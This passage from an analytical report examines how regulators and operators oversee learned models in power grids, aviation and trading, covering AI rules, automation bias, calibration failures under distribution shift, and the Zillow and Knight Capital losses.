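NERC's standards don't settle who is responsible when a model's decision violates them. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) raises the question of whether such a violation would carry the same penalties as one caused by a human decision, and advises power generators to require a person to approve decisions that affect safety. It also notes that NERC's security standards require strict control of changes to critical systems, which is difficult if a model changes often.

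State regulators have only begun to ask how utilities use AI. According to Mondaq, no state utility commission had addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination. On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered gas, water and electric utilities to report on their use of AI, which Walton (2026) describes as an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

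New York began its audit of utilities' use of AI without any findings. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year and had 60 days, until mid-November, to submit their first reports. Officials want to know which types of AI the utilities use and for what. They named failure and misconfiguration as a new category of risk, and will use the reports to decide what rules are needed. In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned for a similar review of that state's utilities. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) says the review would cover the level of human oversight for each system.

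An inventory is a modest start, but regulators can't ask whether a utility is using a model outside its domain until they know the model exists.

Federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility, describe the intended use and its risks, measure those risks, and act on the results. It applies to every industry and sets no error limits.

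The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave more specific advice in December 2025, when it published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with Australia's cybersecurity agency and other partners. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and switches. CISA advises owners to establish that AI suits the task before they install it, to test it, and to keep people responsible for safety. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

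### How aviation links the domain to the evidence

Aviation regulators have worked out the link between domain, data and performance in more detail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) groups learned systems by how much they do alone. A Level 1 system assists a person, a Level 2 system works with a person as a team, and a Level 3 system acts largely by itself. EASA's 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2.

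In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The November proposal isn't law, so manufacturers don't have to follow it.

The standards bodies SAE International (United States) and EUROCAE (Europe) have been writing a joint standard for the development process, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The draft covers models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, so it doesn't apply to a controller that keeps learning in flight, as NASA's did.

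EASA's approach can be illustrated with a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft.

1. The engineers define the operating domain, for example daylight, visibility above 5 km and altitudes below 3,000 metres.
2. They collect images and show that these are *complete*, meaning that they cover the whole domain, and *representative*, meaning that conditions appear about as often as they will in service.
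3. They train the model and test it on images that played no part in training.
4. They state how far performance in service could differ from the test result.
5. In flight, the system monitors whether conditions are still inside the domain and tells the pilot when they aren't.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose that 95% of other aircraft appear against the sky and 5% against the ground. A system could detect 98% of all aircraft while detecting 99.5% of those against the sky but only 69.5% of those against the ground. A representative test set would contain few aircraft against the ground, so engineers who looked only at the overall rate could miss the problem. They can detect it by collecting extra images of aircraft against the ground and reporting performance separately for each condition.

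For the fourth step, engineers can use a standard result from statistics. If they test a model on n independent cases, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the test error rate by more than ε is at most

exp(−2nε²)

To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured rate, designers need about 15,000 test images, the value of n that solves exp(−2n × 0.0001) = 0.05. The same assurance for each of ten conditions requires 150,000 images. The result assumes that the test cases resemble those in service, so the domain must be defined first. It is also far too weak to demonstrate the very low failure rates that aviation requires for catastrophic events, so designers still need other safeguards.

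Covering a domain completely is hard. If an engineer describes conditions with ten variables and divides each into five bands, there are about 9.8 million combinations. Ten years of hourly records from a power grid contain 87,600 hours, less than 1% of that number. Most of the missing combinations are impossible or very unlikely, but some could occur, such as a heat wave on a public holiday with a power line out of service. A check that tests each variable separately would accept such an hour as inside the domain.

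### A safety argument for a demand forecast

A *safety argument* connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it, through smaller claims that people can examine one by one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson, Picardi and colleagues, University of York, 2021) sets out a method called AMLAS for making such arguments about learned models. It has six stages, from defining the model's role to putting it into service.

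Suppose a grid operator wants to use a learned model to forecast demand one hour ahead, and holds 2,500 MW of reserve for hours when demand exceeds the forecast. The table gives a short argument in this style, with one claim for each stage.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Forecast errors will not force the operator to disconnect customers | Study of what happens when the forecast is too low, and proof that the 2,500 MW is available within the hour |
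| Requirement | Inside the domain, demand exceeds the forecast by more than 2,500 MW in at most one hour in 10,000 | Calculation of how often the grid can tolerate a shortage |
| Data | The records cover the whole domain | Number of hours for each combination of temperature, season and type of day |
| Learning | Developers chose the model for its largest errors as well as its average | Record of the models they tried and the results |
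| Verification | The model meets the requirement on hours that played no part in building it | Separate team's test results, including results for each part of the domain |
| Deployment | The control room uses the forecast only inside the domain | Tests of the automatic domain check and the backup forecast, and drills with operators |

Such an argument is useful because it shows which claim fails. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, gives enough figures to try one on a simple model. Dziho compared four types of model using hourly Texas demand from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 480 MW, and the *root mean squared error*, which gives more weight to large errors, was 670 MW. The model is only an illustration, and Texas RE doesn't develop or operate any such system.

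Whether the requirement is achievable depends on how the forecast errors are distributed. If they followed a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 670 MW, demand would exceed the forecast by more than 2,500 MW about once in 10,500 hours, and the requirement would look achievable. But with a bell curve, the average absolute error would be about 535 MW, or 80% of the root mean squared error. The actual figure is 480 MW, or 72%, which indicates more small errors and more very large ones. A *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, has a ratio of 71%. With that distribution, demand would exceed the forecast by more than 2,500 MW once in about 390 hours, or 22 times a year. These two error measures aren't enough to determine which distribution is right, but they are enough to make the bell-curve estimate unsafe.

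The verification claim also has too few test hours behind it. Two years contain only 17,544 hours, and most are needed for training. Setting aside a fifth would leave about 3,500 for the test. Even if none of those hours had a shortfall above 2,500 MW, the rule of three would support only a rate below one in 1,170 hours. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 test hours, nearly three and a half years, and more if errors in neighbouring hours are related.

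The data claim also fails. Dziho points out that the model has no information on weather, holidays or seasons. His figures also suggest that the test hours covered a narrow range of conditions. The model's R² score, the share of the variation in demand that it explains, is 0.94. If this comes from the same test as the 670 MW, demand in the test had a standard deviation of about 2,700 MW, the square root of 670²/(1 − 0.94). Texas demand often rises by more than 20,000 MW between the early morning and late afternoon of a summer day.

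The operator could respond by adding weather data, testing on more years or holding more reserve. It could also accept a weaker claim, such as one large shortfall in 1,000 hours, and show that it can call on other power in those hours. Each option has drawbacks, but the operator at least has to choose one openly to complete the argument.

A safety argument can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the dangers that caused the fire. Its preparers had assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. People can make the same assumption about a model with years of good forecasts. The best protection is probably a reviewer whose job is to look for evidence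 against each claim.

### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires part of this approach. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirements for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

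The provider of a high-risk system will have to:

- manage its risks throughout its life;
- use data that suit the intended purpose and are sufficiently representative;
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs;
- state the system's accuracy and the conditions in which it performs as intended;
- design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it.

The company that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. For infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. This check is weaker than aviation certification, in which an authority examines the manufacturer's evidence before the aircraft enters service.

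The Act's preamble describes a safety component as something that directly protects infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A utility could argue that the Act's duties for safety components don't apply to a demand forecast, because the forecast doesn't directly protect anything and the grid needs it to function. Yet a forecast that is 4,000 MW too low can do more damage than a faulty pressure alarm. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare information for a human decision, which could exclude other advisory tools.

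None of these duties apply to algorithmic trading, which, as ESMA notes, isn't on the high-risk list.

### Whether the operator catches the mistake

Requiring a person to decide assumes that the person will notice when the model is wrong. Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, suggest that people often don't.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked students to monitor instruments in a simplified flight task. Some had an automatic aid that announced events, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65% of responses followed it, even though the instruments contradicted it and the students knew the instruments were always correct.

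Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong prediction. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the rating was right, the least experienced radiologists judged about 80% of scans correctly and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%.

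The experiments show that an operator's check isn't independent of the model, although the participants weren't grid operators and the students had little at stake. A control room also has several people and several sources of data. Suppose that a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and that an operator working without it would miss 3% of such situations. If the two were independent, an error would go undetected about once in 33,000 hours. If the operator misses 41% of the model's errors because she relies on it, the rate is once in about 2,400 hours, which is still better than the model alone.

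False alarms are another difficulty. Dziho's second example is a model that flags points on a local network where voltage may become unsafe. In a test, it found 16 of the 21 points at risk and wrongly flagged two of the 24 normal ones. Nearly half the points in that test were at risk. If the real share were 1%, then among 10,000 points the model would flag about 76 of the 100 at risk and 825 normal ones. Only one alert in 12 would be real, and operators would soon ignore them, much as Citigroup's traders ignored their pop-ups.

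Training can make operators less likely to accept a model's advice without checking it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people control a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A utility could include wrong forecasts in its drills. It could also ask operators to write down their own estimate before they see the model's.

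Another objection is that the operator may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. If a utility gives an operator the final say but no time, training or information to disagree with the model, the arrangement protects the company more than its customers. Any requirement for a human decision should therefore include measuring how often operators overrule the model and whether they are right to do so.

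### Time to react

Operators also need time to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take control from an automated car. They took 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages for different conditions ranged from under one second to about 20. These drivers mostly had to steer or brake, and deciding which power station to start takes longer.

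Grid operators usually have that time. NERC's standards give them 15 minutes to restore the balance after the sudden loss of a large power station, and they may have an hour or more when a forecast starts to go wrong. Machines already handle faster events. When a tree touches a power line, protective relays disconnect it within a fraction of a second, and power stations respond automatically to a fall in frequency within seconds. Nobody suggests that an operator should approve these actions, so the rule that a person decides covers only the slower decisions, even in a control room.

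High-frequency trading consists almost entirely of decisions made too fast for a person to review. Suppose that a person needs five seconds to review an order and a program sends 100 orders a second. The firm would need 500 reviewers working at once. Every order would also be delayed by five seconds, which is the shortest forecast horizon that Edward Manoharan and colleagues tested. A program that reacts in ten microseconds could make 20,000 decisions in the fifth of a second that a person needs to respond to a light.

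Monitoring the program afterwards has similar limits. RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. A faulty program that buys $500,000 of shares 100 times a second could buy $250 million in that time, and another $135 million if a trader then took 2.7 seconds to press the stop button. The $20 million position cap discussed earlier would stop it after 0.4 seconds.

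A trading firm can still use an operating domain if a machine enforces it. The firm might allow a model to trade only while the spread is below three ticks, price data are less than a millisecond old and volatility is within the range of the test data. A program can check these conditions before each order. People set the conditions before trading starts and review them when the program stops trading. But leaving the domain is harder for a trading firm to handle than for a grid operator, because the firm may already hold a large position that it can't sell during a market panic.

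## Does stated confidence hold when conditions change?

A system that acts on stated confidence needs that confidence to be accurate in a crisis, when mistakes do the most harm. People who prefer hard limits and fallbacks expect it to be inaccurate then. The evidence mostly supports them for the first hours or days of a crisis and for conditions that have never occurred before. The evidence for stated confidence is stronger when a crisis resembles an earlier one and the system still has a record of its errors from that time.

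### Calibration fitted on ordinary data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on copies distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on online ads, replacing a growing share of its inputs with random values.

The table shows the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Each cell gives the median error over the altered test sets, followed by the error that a quarter of the sets exceeded. Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant, which the researchers chose using unaltered data. The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

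| Test data | Uncorrected network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| Large photographs | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling helped with photographs, but its error still grew as the distortion increased. On advertisement clicks, it did worse than no correction. In the trading example with a threshold of 0.8, a model that is overconfident by 0.18 is right on 67% of the forecasts it makes with 0.85 confidence. The expected profit at that confidence is 0.25 per trade, but the actual result is an average loss of 0.65.

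Inputs unlike anything in the training data caused larger errors. In a test on bacterial DNA, some sequences came from kinds of bacteria the model had not been trained to recognise. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with a stated confidence of 90% or more were right.

Blurred photographs are an artificial test. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines changes that happen in practice, such as a new hospital scanner or a different region, using 420 classifiers trained across eight tasks. Ensembles again did well, especially when built from large pretrained models. But the methods that improved calibration in new conditions often made it worse in ordinary ones. A regulator who audits calibration only on ordinary data could therefore prefer the model that is worse calibrated in a crisis.

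Recent work hasn't removed the basic problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400, and temperature scaling left it at 0.403. The scaling constant was fitted to clear images, which hold no information about cloud. A different kind of output layer roughly halved the overconfidence in heavy cloud at similar accuracy. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a new training method and reports lower errors than most rivals at every strength of distortion. However, those results come from the method's developers, and the image tests use the same type of distorted photographs as the 2019 study.

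### Ranges for conditions beyond the data

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 ways of producing 95% ranges on seven datasets. For each dataset, they chose a condition that changes in real use. For a power station, for example, they trained on the coolest 75% of hours and tested on the hottest 25%.

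When the test cases came from the same conditions as the training data, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of true values on every dataset. In the hardest test, the 11 methods that always give a range each had average coverage between 40% and 75%. Coverage depended more on the type of change than on the method. It averaged 46% on the five datasets where the test conditions lay outside the training range, and 81% on the two where the inputs looked similar but their relation to the outcome had changed.

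Decision trees failed on inputs beyond their training range because they give any such input the same prediction as the nearest one inside it. In one dataset, the researchers trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25% and tested on buildings with 40%. Buildings with more glass need more heating, but two tree-based methods predicted an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre when the true average was 25.4. Their prediction ranges contained the true value in at most 4% of cases. The tree-based models in ERCOT's forecasts share this weakness.

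Another method, Gaussian process regression, widens its ranges as inputs move away from the data. On a dataset about ships' engines, one version covered every true value, but its ranges were twice as wide as the whole spread of outcomes, and a grid operator would learn nothing from such a forecast. Choosing settings on the training data didn't solve the problem either, because improvements there predicted improvements in the first two kinds of test but not in the hardest.

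The failures can also last for months. Lawal and colleagues calibrated ranges for a low-cost air-quality sensor on data from before December and used them through the winter. One conformal method's ranges had covered 93% to 97% of readings in the earlier months. Nothing in those months had indicated that coverage would drop, but from December to March the same method's ranges covered 86% to 93% of readings, and the Gaussian process ranges covered only 69% to 74%.

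### Electricity demand in the lockdowns of 2020

The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed electricity demand, and forecasting models had no comparable change in their data. France's main electricity supplier, EDF, uses a *generalized additive model*, which adds together a fitted curve for each input, such as temperature or time of year. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that such models usually miss French demand by about 1%. In the first few weeks of the lockdown they missed it by about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

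These errors come from single-number forecasts with no stated range, but similar errors could make a stated range unreliable. If errors follow a bell curve and average 1% in size, a 90% range extends about 2.1% either side of the forecast. If demand then settles 5% lower and varies as much as before, this range contains actual demand about 1% of the time.

The pandemic's effect on forecast errors varied by region. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) compares operators' errors in April 2019 and April 2020. California's forecasts went from 1.28% to 5.39% too high. Germany's went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so its errors became slightly smaller.

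The grids were fortunate that demand fell, because a sudden rise of 5% would have been much more dangerous.

Obst and colleagues kept the fitted curves and multiplied each one by a factor that a program updated as new demand figures arrived. They also set the program to allow a large change on the date the lockdown began. For the first days they used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier. They report errors close to those before the pandemic. But this method relied on people knowing that something had changed and when, and forecasters in Italy had no earlier country to draw on.

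Adapting to unusual conditions can also cause errors when conditions return to normal. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested forecasts up to a year ahead for France and Germany. Forecasts that started in spring 2020 carried the low lockdown demand forward and stayed too low for much of the following year. An operator who relied on them could have planned too little generation.

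### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can remove extreme events from a model's training data and test whether it still predicts them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version of an AI weather model on all the data and another without any cyclone of Category 3 or above, then tested both on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. The second version could not forecast these storms accurately, even though it was about as accurate as the first for global weather. A standard test would therefore not have revealed the difference.

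A third version, trained on data that left out strong storms from only one ocean region, kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. In a separate study, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that one AI model had forecast Dubai's record rain of April 2024 eight days ahead. They attribute this to similar storms from other regions in its training data.

*NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) gives a possible reason for the failures. Developers train global AI weather models to reduce error over the whole atmosphere, so predicting a single storm correctly lowers the training error only slightly.

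The studies by Sun and colleagues concern single forecasts, whereas *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models that give a range of possible outcomes on 178 tropical cyclones. Forecasts scored well if they were accurate and no vaguer than necessary. The two models tested in operational versions had a larger advantage over a leading physics-based system near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is good evidence that learned models can state useful uncertainty for dangerous storms, but weaker evidence about unprecedented ones, because probably few of the 178 were more extreme than any storm in the training data.

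### Widening the range after each miss

Split conformal prediction, which sets a range from the size of past errors, assumes that the next error will resemble the old ones. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that needs no such assumption. After each outcome, it changes the miss rate that the next range aims for:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t))

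Here α is the permitted long-run miss rate, such as 0.1, and α(t) is the rate the method aims for at step t. The value err(t) is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005.

With these numbers, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, which makes the next range wider. A hit raises it by 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, which makes the next range slightly narrower, so nine hits cancel one miss.

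Suppose a grid operator has 99 past forecast errors that follow a bell curve, and the 90th smallest is 600 MW. A shock then leaves demand 1,500 MW below every forecast. For simplicity, the model and the list of past errors stay the same.

| Misses in a row | α(t) | Past error used | Range around the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1000 | 90th smallest | ±600 MW |
| 5 | 0.0775 | 93rd | ±660 MW |
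| 10 | 0.0550 | 95th | ±715 MW |
| 15 | 0.0325 | 97th | ±790 MW |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 99th | ±940 MW |
| 21 | 0.0055 | none large enough | unlimited |

The first 21 ranges all miss. The next nine are unlimited, so they can't miss, but they are useless. They raise α(t) back to 0.01, the range shrinks to ±940 MW, and it misses again. This pattern then repeats, so coverage from that point is exactly 90%.

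In practice the operator would add the new errors to the list, and the ranges would become more sensible. But with hourly forecasts, the operator would still have no valid range for the first 21 hours. Those hours are only 0.24% of a year, so the annual coverage would hardly change.

The proof that long-run coverage is right also shows why it promises little about the short run. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

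α(T+1) = α(1) + γ·(T·α − number of misses)

α(t) can't go far below 0, because the range is then unlimited and the next outcome is a hit, which raises α(t). For a similar reason, it can't go far above 1. The number of misses in T predictions therefore stays close to T·α. If α(1) is 0.1 and γ is 0.005, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 181/T. Guaranteeing a difference of no more than one percentage point takes 18,100 predictions, or about two years of hourly forecasts or 72 years of daily market data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one.

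A larger step shortens the delay. With γ = 0.05, the range in the example becomes unlimited after three misses. But even a good 90% range misses one time in ten by chance, and two chance misses in a row would widen the range in the example from ±600 to ±940 MW. It would then take 18 hits to return to ±600 MW.

A fast trading program can send many orders during the delay, even though the delay is short. If a program makes one forecast every five seconds and learns the result before the next, 21 consecutive misses take 105 seconds. A program that sends 100 orders a second would send 10,500 orders in that time. A position cap takes effect at the first order that would exceed it.

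Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of shares, including those of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Ranges with a fixed target missed far too often, while coverage for the adaptive ones stayed close to 90%. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days. Even 21 misses in a row would lower that average by only about four percentage points, so the test can't show whether the ranges held in the first weeks.

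### Coverage on stressed trading days

Studies that look at stressed days separately find much lower coverage. *Distributional conformal prediction* (2019) reported that a standard 90% range for daily share returns could cover only about 50% of them when volatility was high.

*Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (Aich, Aich and Jain, 2025) compares ten forecasting methods on 13 financial series from January 2019 to May 2025. Its main conformal method aimed to predict ranges that would contain the actual outcome 95% of the time, and it achieved 95.23% on the S&P 500 share index. From February to April 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, the figure was 80%. The published percentages fit a period of 55 trading days, so the outcome fell outside the predicted range on 11 days instead of the expected three.

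A GARCH model, a standard statistical method that widens its ranges after large price moves, covered 94.55% of S&P 500 returns in those months but only 70.91% of gold returns. The conformal method covered 87.27% of gold returns. A firm that chose the GARCH model because it worked well for shares would have been badly misled about gold in the same crisis.

*Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage* (Han and Lin, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on why ranges fail. Han and Lin forecast the gap between the next day's highest and lowest prices for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 US shares, from 2012 to 2025. They counted a day as stressed if the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US share prices, was at 30 or more the day before. Of the 3,520 days, 156 were stressed.

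Overall, 90% ranges covered 90.0% of outcomes for both the funds and the shares. On the stressed days, they covered 76% for the funds and 78% for the shares with Gibbs and Candès's update, and 70% and 73% without it. The update closed less than a third of the gap to 90%.

Han and Lin attribute much of the remaining gap to the method's short memory. It kept only the last 250 errors, about a year's worth, so it had often dropped the errors from one crisis before the next began. They tried keeping some older errors from days with a similar VIX, first within the same limit of 250 and then without a limit.

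| Errors kept | Coverage on stressed days, funds | Coverage on stressed days, shares | Average width, funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 250 | 75.8% | 77.6% | 0.026 |
| 250, with some reserved for each level of the VIX | 84.8% | 86.2% | 0.035 |
| Recent errors and all older ones from similar days | 90.1% | 90.9% | 0.042 |

The last row is the best evidence for acting on stated confidence. With a long enough memory, the ranges were right on stressed days, although they had to be about 60% wider. A trading program that used them would rightly make fewer or smaller trades.

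The results for stressed days exclude the initial shock, because days are classified by the previous day's VIX and the first day above 30 therefore counts as calm. There were only 13 stressed periods, which Han and Lin consider too few to draw conclusions about individual episodes. The method also needs errors from past crises of the same type, and an operator in March 2020 had none from an earlier lockdown.

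### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could check whether an input resembles the model's training data and decline to use the model if it doesn't. The model's own confidence is a poor way to check this. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them images that weren't digits. With most of the methods tested, the networks were highly confident in their answers.

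*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (Gu and Easwaran, 2019) uses only the training data, not the model's output, to judge how familiar an input is.

1. Treat the space of possible inputs as if artificial points filled it evenly.
2. Use a decision tree to divide the space into boxes that contain mostly real records or mostly artificial points.
3. Give each box a score based on how densely real records fill it.
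4. When a new input falls in a box with a low score, reject the prediction and use a fallback.

Suppose temperatures above 38 °C cover a tenth of the temperature range in a power grid's records, but only one record in 1,000 is that hot. Records there are a hundred times sparser than average, so the operator would switch to a fallback forecast.

Gu and Easwaran illustrate the need for this with a program that predicts from two distance sensors whether a robot is turning sharply right. It was almost 100% accurate on its training data but 66% accurate on test data, and it was very confident in areas where it had no data. In their experiments, models generally made more errors in boxes with low scores.

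One of the methods that Lawal and colleagues tested also declines to give a range when new inputs differ too much from the calibration data. On the five datasets where conditions lay outside the training range, it declined 98% of the time. For the power station, it gave a range for only 5% of the hottest hours, and 93% of those ranges contained the true value. Declining seems right, but an operator would still need another forecast for the other 95% of those hours. On a concrete-strength dataset, the method gave a range for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those ranges were right.

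The check also can't detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. On the first day of the French lockdown, the weather, the date and the previous day's demand could all have looked familiar. By the next day recent demand was lower, but it could still have looked familiar, because Obst and colleagues found that the daily pattern had come to resemble a normal Saturday's. The inputs could therefore pass the check while the forecasts were 5% wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should work alongside a monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes, which will catch such a change but only after some errors.

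### What result would settle the question

The existing studies use data that researchers already had, and most average over weeks or years. A decisive test would fix the model, the method and the maximum useful width of the ranges before a crisis, then count the outcomes that fall outside the ranges from the first hour or day of the crisis.

Suppose the test uses the first ten daily ranges in each crisis, and four or more misses count as a failure. An accurate 90% range would fail about 1% of the time. If misses were independent, a range with 76% coverage, which the funds' ranges had on Han and Lin's stressed days, would fail about 20% of the time. By the rule of three, 30 crises without a failure would be evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. A range with 76% coverage would have about one chance in 800 of passing all 30.

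That result would justify acting on stated confidence in a crisis, at least in crises like those tested. Repeated failures, even with a long memory, would mean that systems need limits that don't depend on confidence. Han and Lin found 13 stressed periods in 14 years, so collecting 30 would take about 32 years at that rate. Adding other countries' markets would help less than it seems, because crises often hit them together.

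Grid operators and weather forecasters could get an answer sooner by creating test cases. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar storms for four other hurricanes. Researchers could run hundreds of these cases through a weather or demand model whose training data included no storms as strong, and count how often the outcomes fell within its stated ranges. The simulated outcomes would have to come from a different, physics-based model, or the test would repeat the learned model's own mistakes.

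A simulated panic can't show whether a trading model's stated confidence would hold in a real one, because the simulation has to assume how other firms' programs will react. Trading firms can find out only by fixing the model's predicted ranges in advance and scoring them against what happens in real crises.

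## Did the large losses come from wrong predictions or from missing limits?

If a firm commits Q dollars and loses a fraction e of each, it loses e × Q. Accurate predictions keep e small, while limits keep Q small even when the predictions are wrong. Calibrated confidence also keeps Q small if the model's stated uncertainty rises with its errors. Failures that investigators or companies have publicly documented help show which matters more.

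In two of the four cases considered here, the predictions failed. These were Zillow's house-price forecasts and Uber's tracking of a pedestrian. Knight Capital's order router made no predictions, and the planners of the Texas grid used statistics on past winters.

### Zillow Offers: a price forecast with too small an error

The US property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold houses through a business called Zillow Offers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021).

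Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow's home-buying business lost about $304 million in the third quarter because Zillow had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). *Zillow Flames Out of iBuying, Cites ‘Unpredictability’* (Williams, 2021) gives a loss of $381 million, and the two figures probably count different costs. Zillow also planned to cut a quarter of its staff.

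In June 2021, Zillow reported that the Zestimate, its public machine-learned estimate of home values, had a median error of 6.9% for homes that were not on the market. That figure measures the gap between an estimate and a sale at about the same time. But a company that renovates a house before selling it needs to know the error of a forecast several months ahead, and Barton effectively admitted in his statement that Zillow had underestimated that error.

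A company that underestimates its forecast error may buy houses it would otherwise turn down. Suppose it expects to make 3% on its houses, and the market's movement over the next few months has a standard deviation of 2% around the forecast. If errors follow a bell curve, the company loses money about 7% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 6%, it loses money about 31% of the time with the same forecast.

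Buying many houses doesn't average this error away. National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021) reports that Zillow had about 7,000 homes left to sell for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, the quarter's purchases cost about $3.9 billion. If each valuation were wrong by 5% in a random, independent direction, the errors would nearly cancel, leaving the total off by about $2 million. If prices across the whole market were 5% below the forecast, Zillow would lose $194 million.

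A limit on unsold homes would have reduced Zillow's loss even with the same forecast. If Zillow had bought only as many homes as it sold that quarter, and had lost the same amount per home, it would have lost about $95 million instead of $304 million. It was instead buying more homes than it sold, and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that the business's revenue had risen 531% in a year.

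Forecast errors may not explain all of Zillow's losses. When Zillow first paused its purchases, in October, it cited a backlog of renovations. Both explanations could be true, since a house that waits longer for renovation sells later, and prices further in the future are harder to forecast. But a company that has just lost several hundred million dollars may also prefer to blame an unpredictable market rather than its own planning.

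### Knight Capital: a limit that nobody had connected

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the cause was old code in the router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

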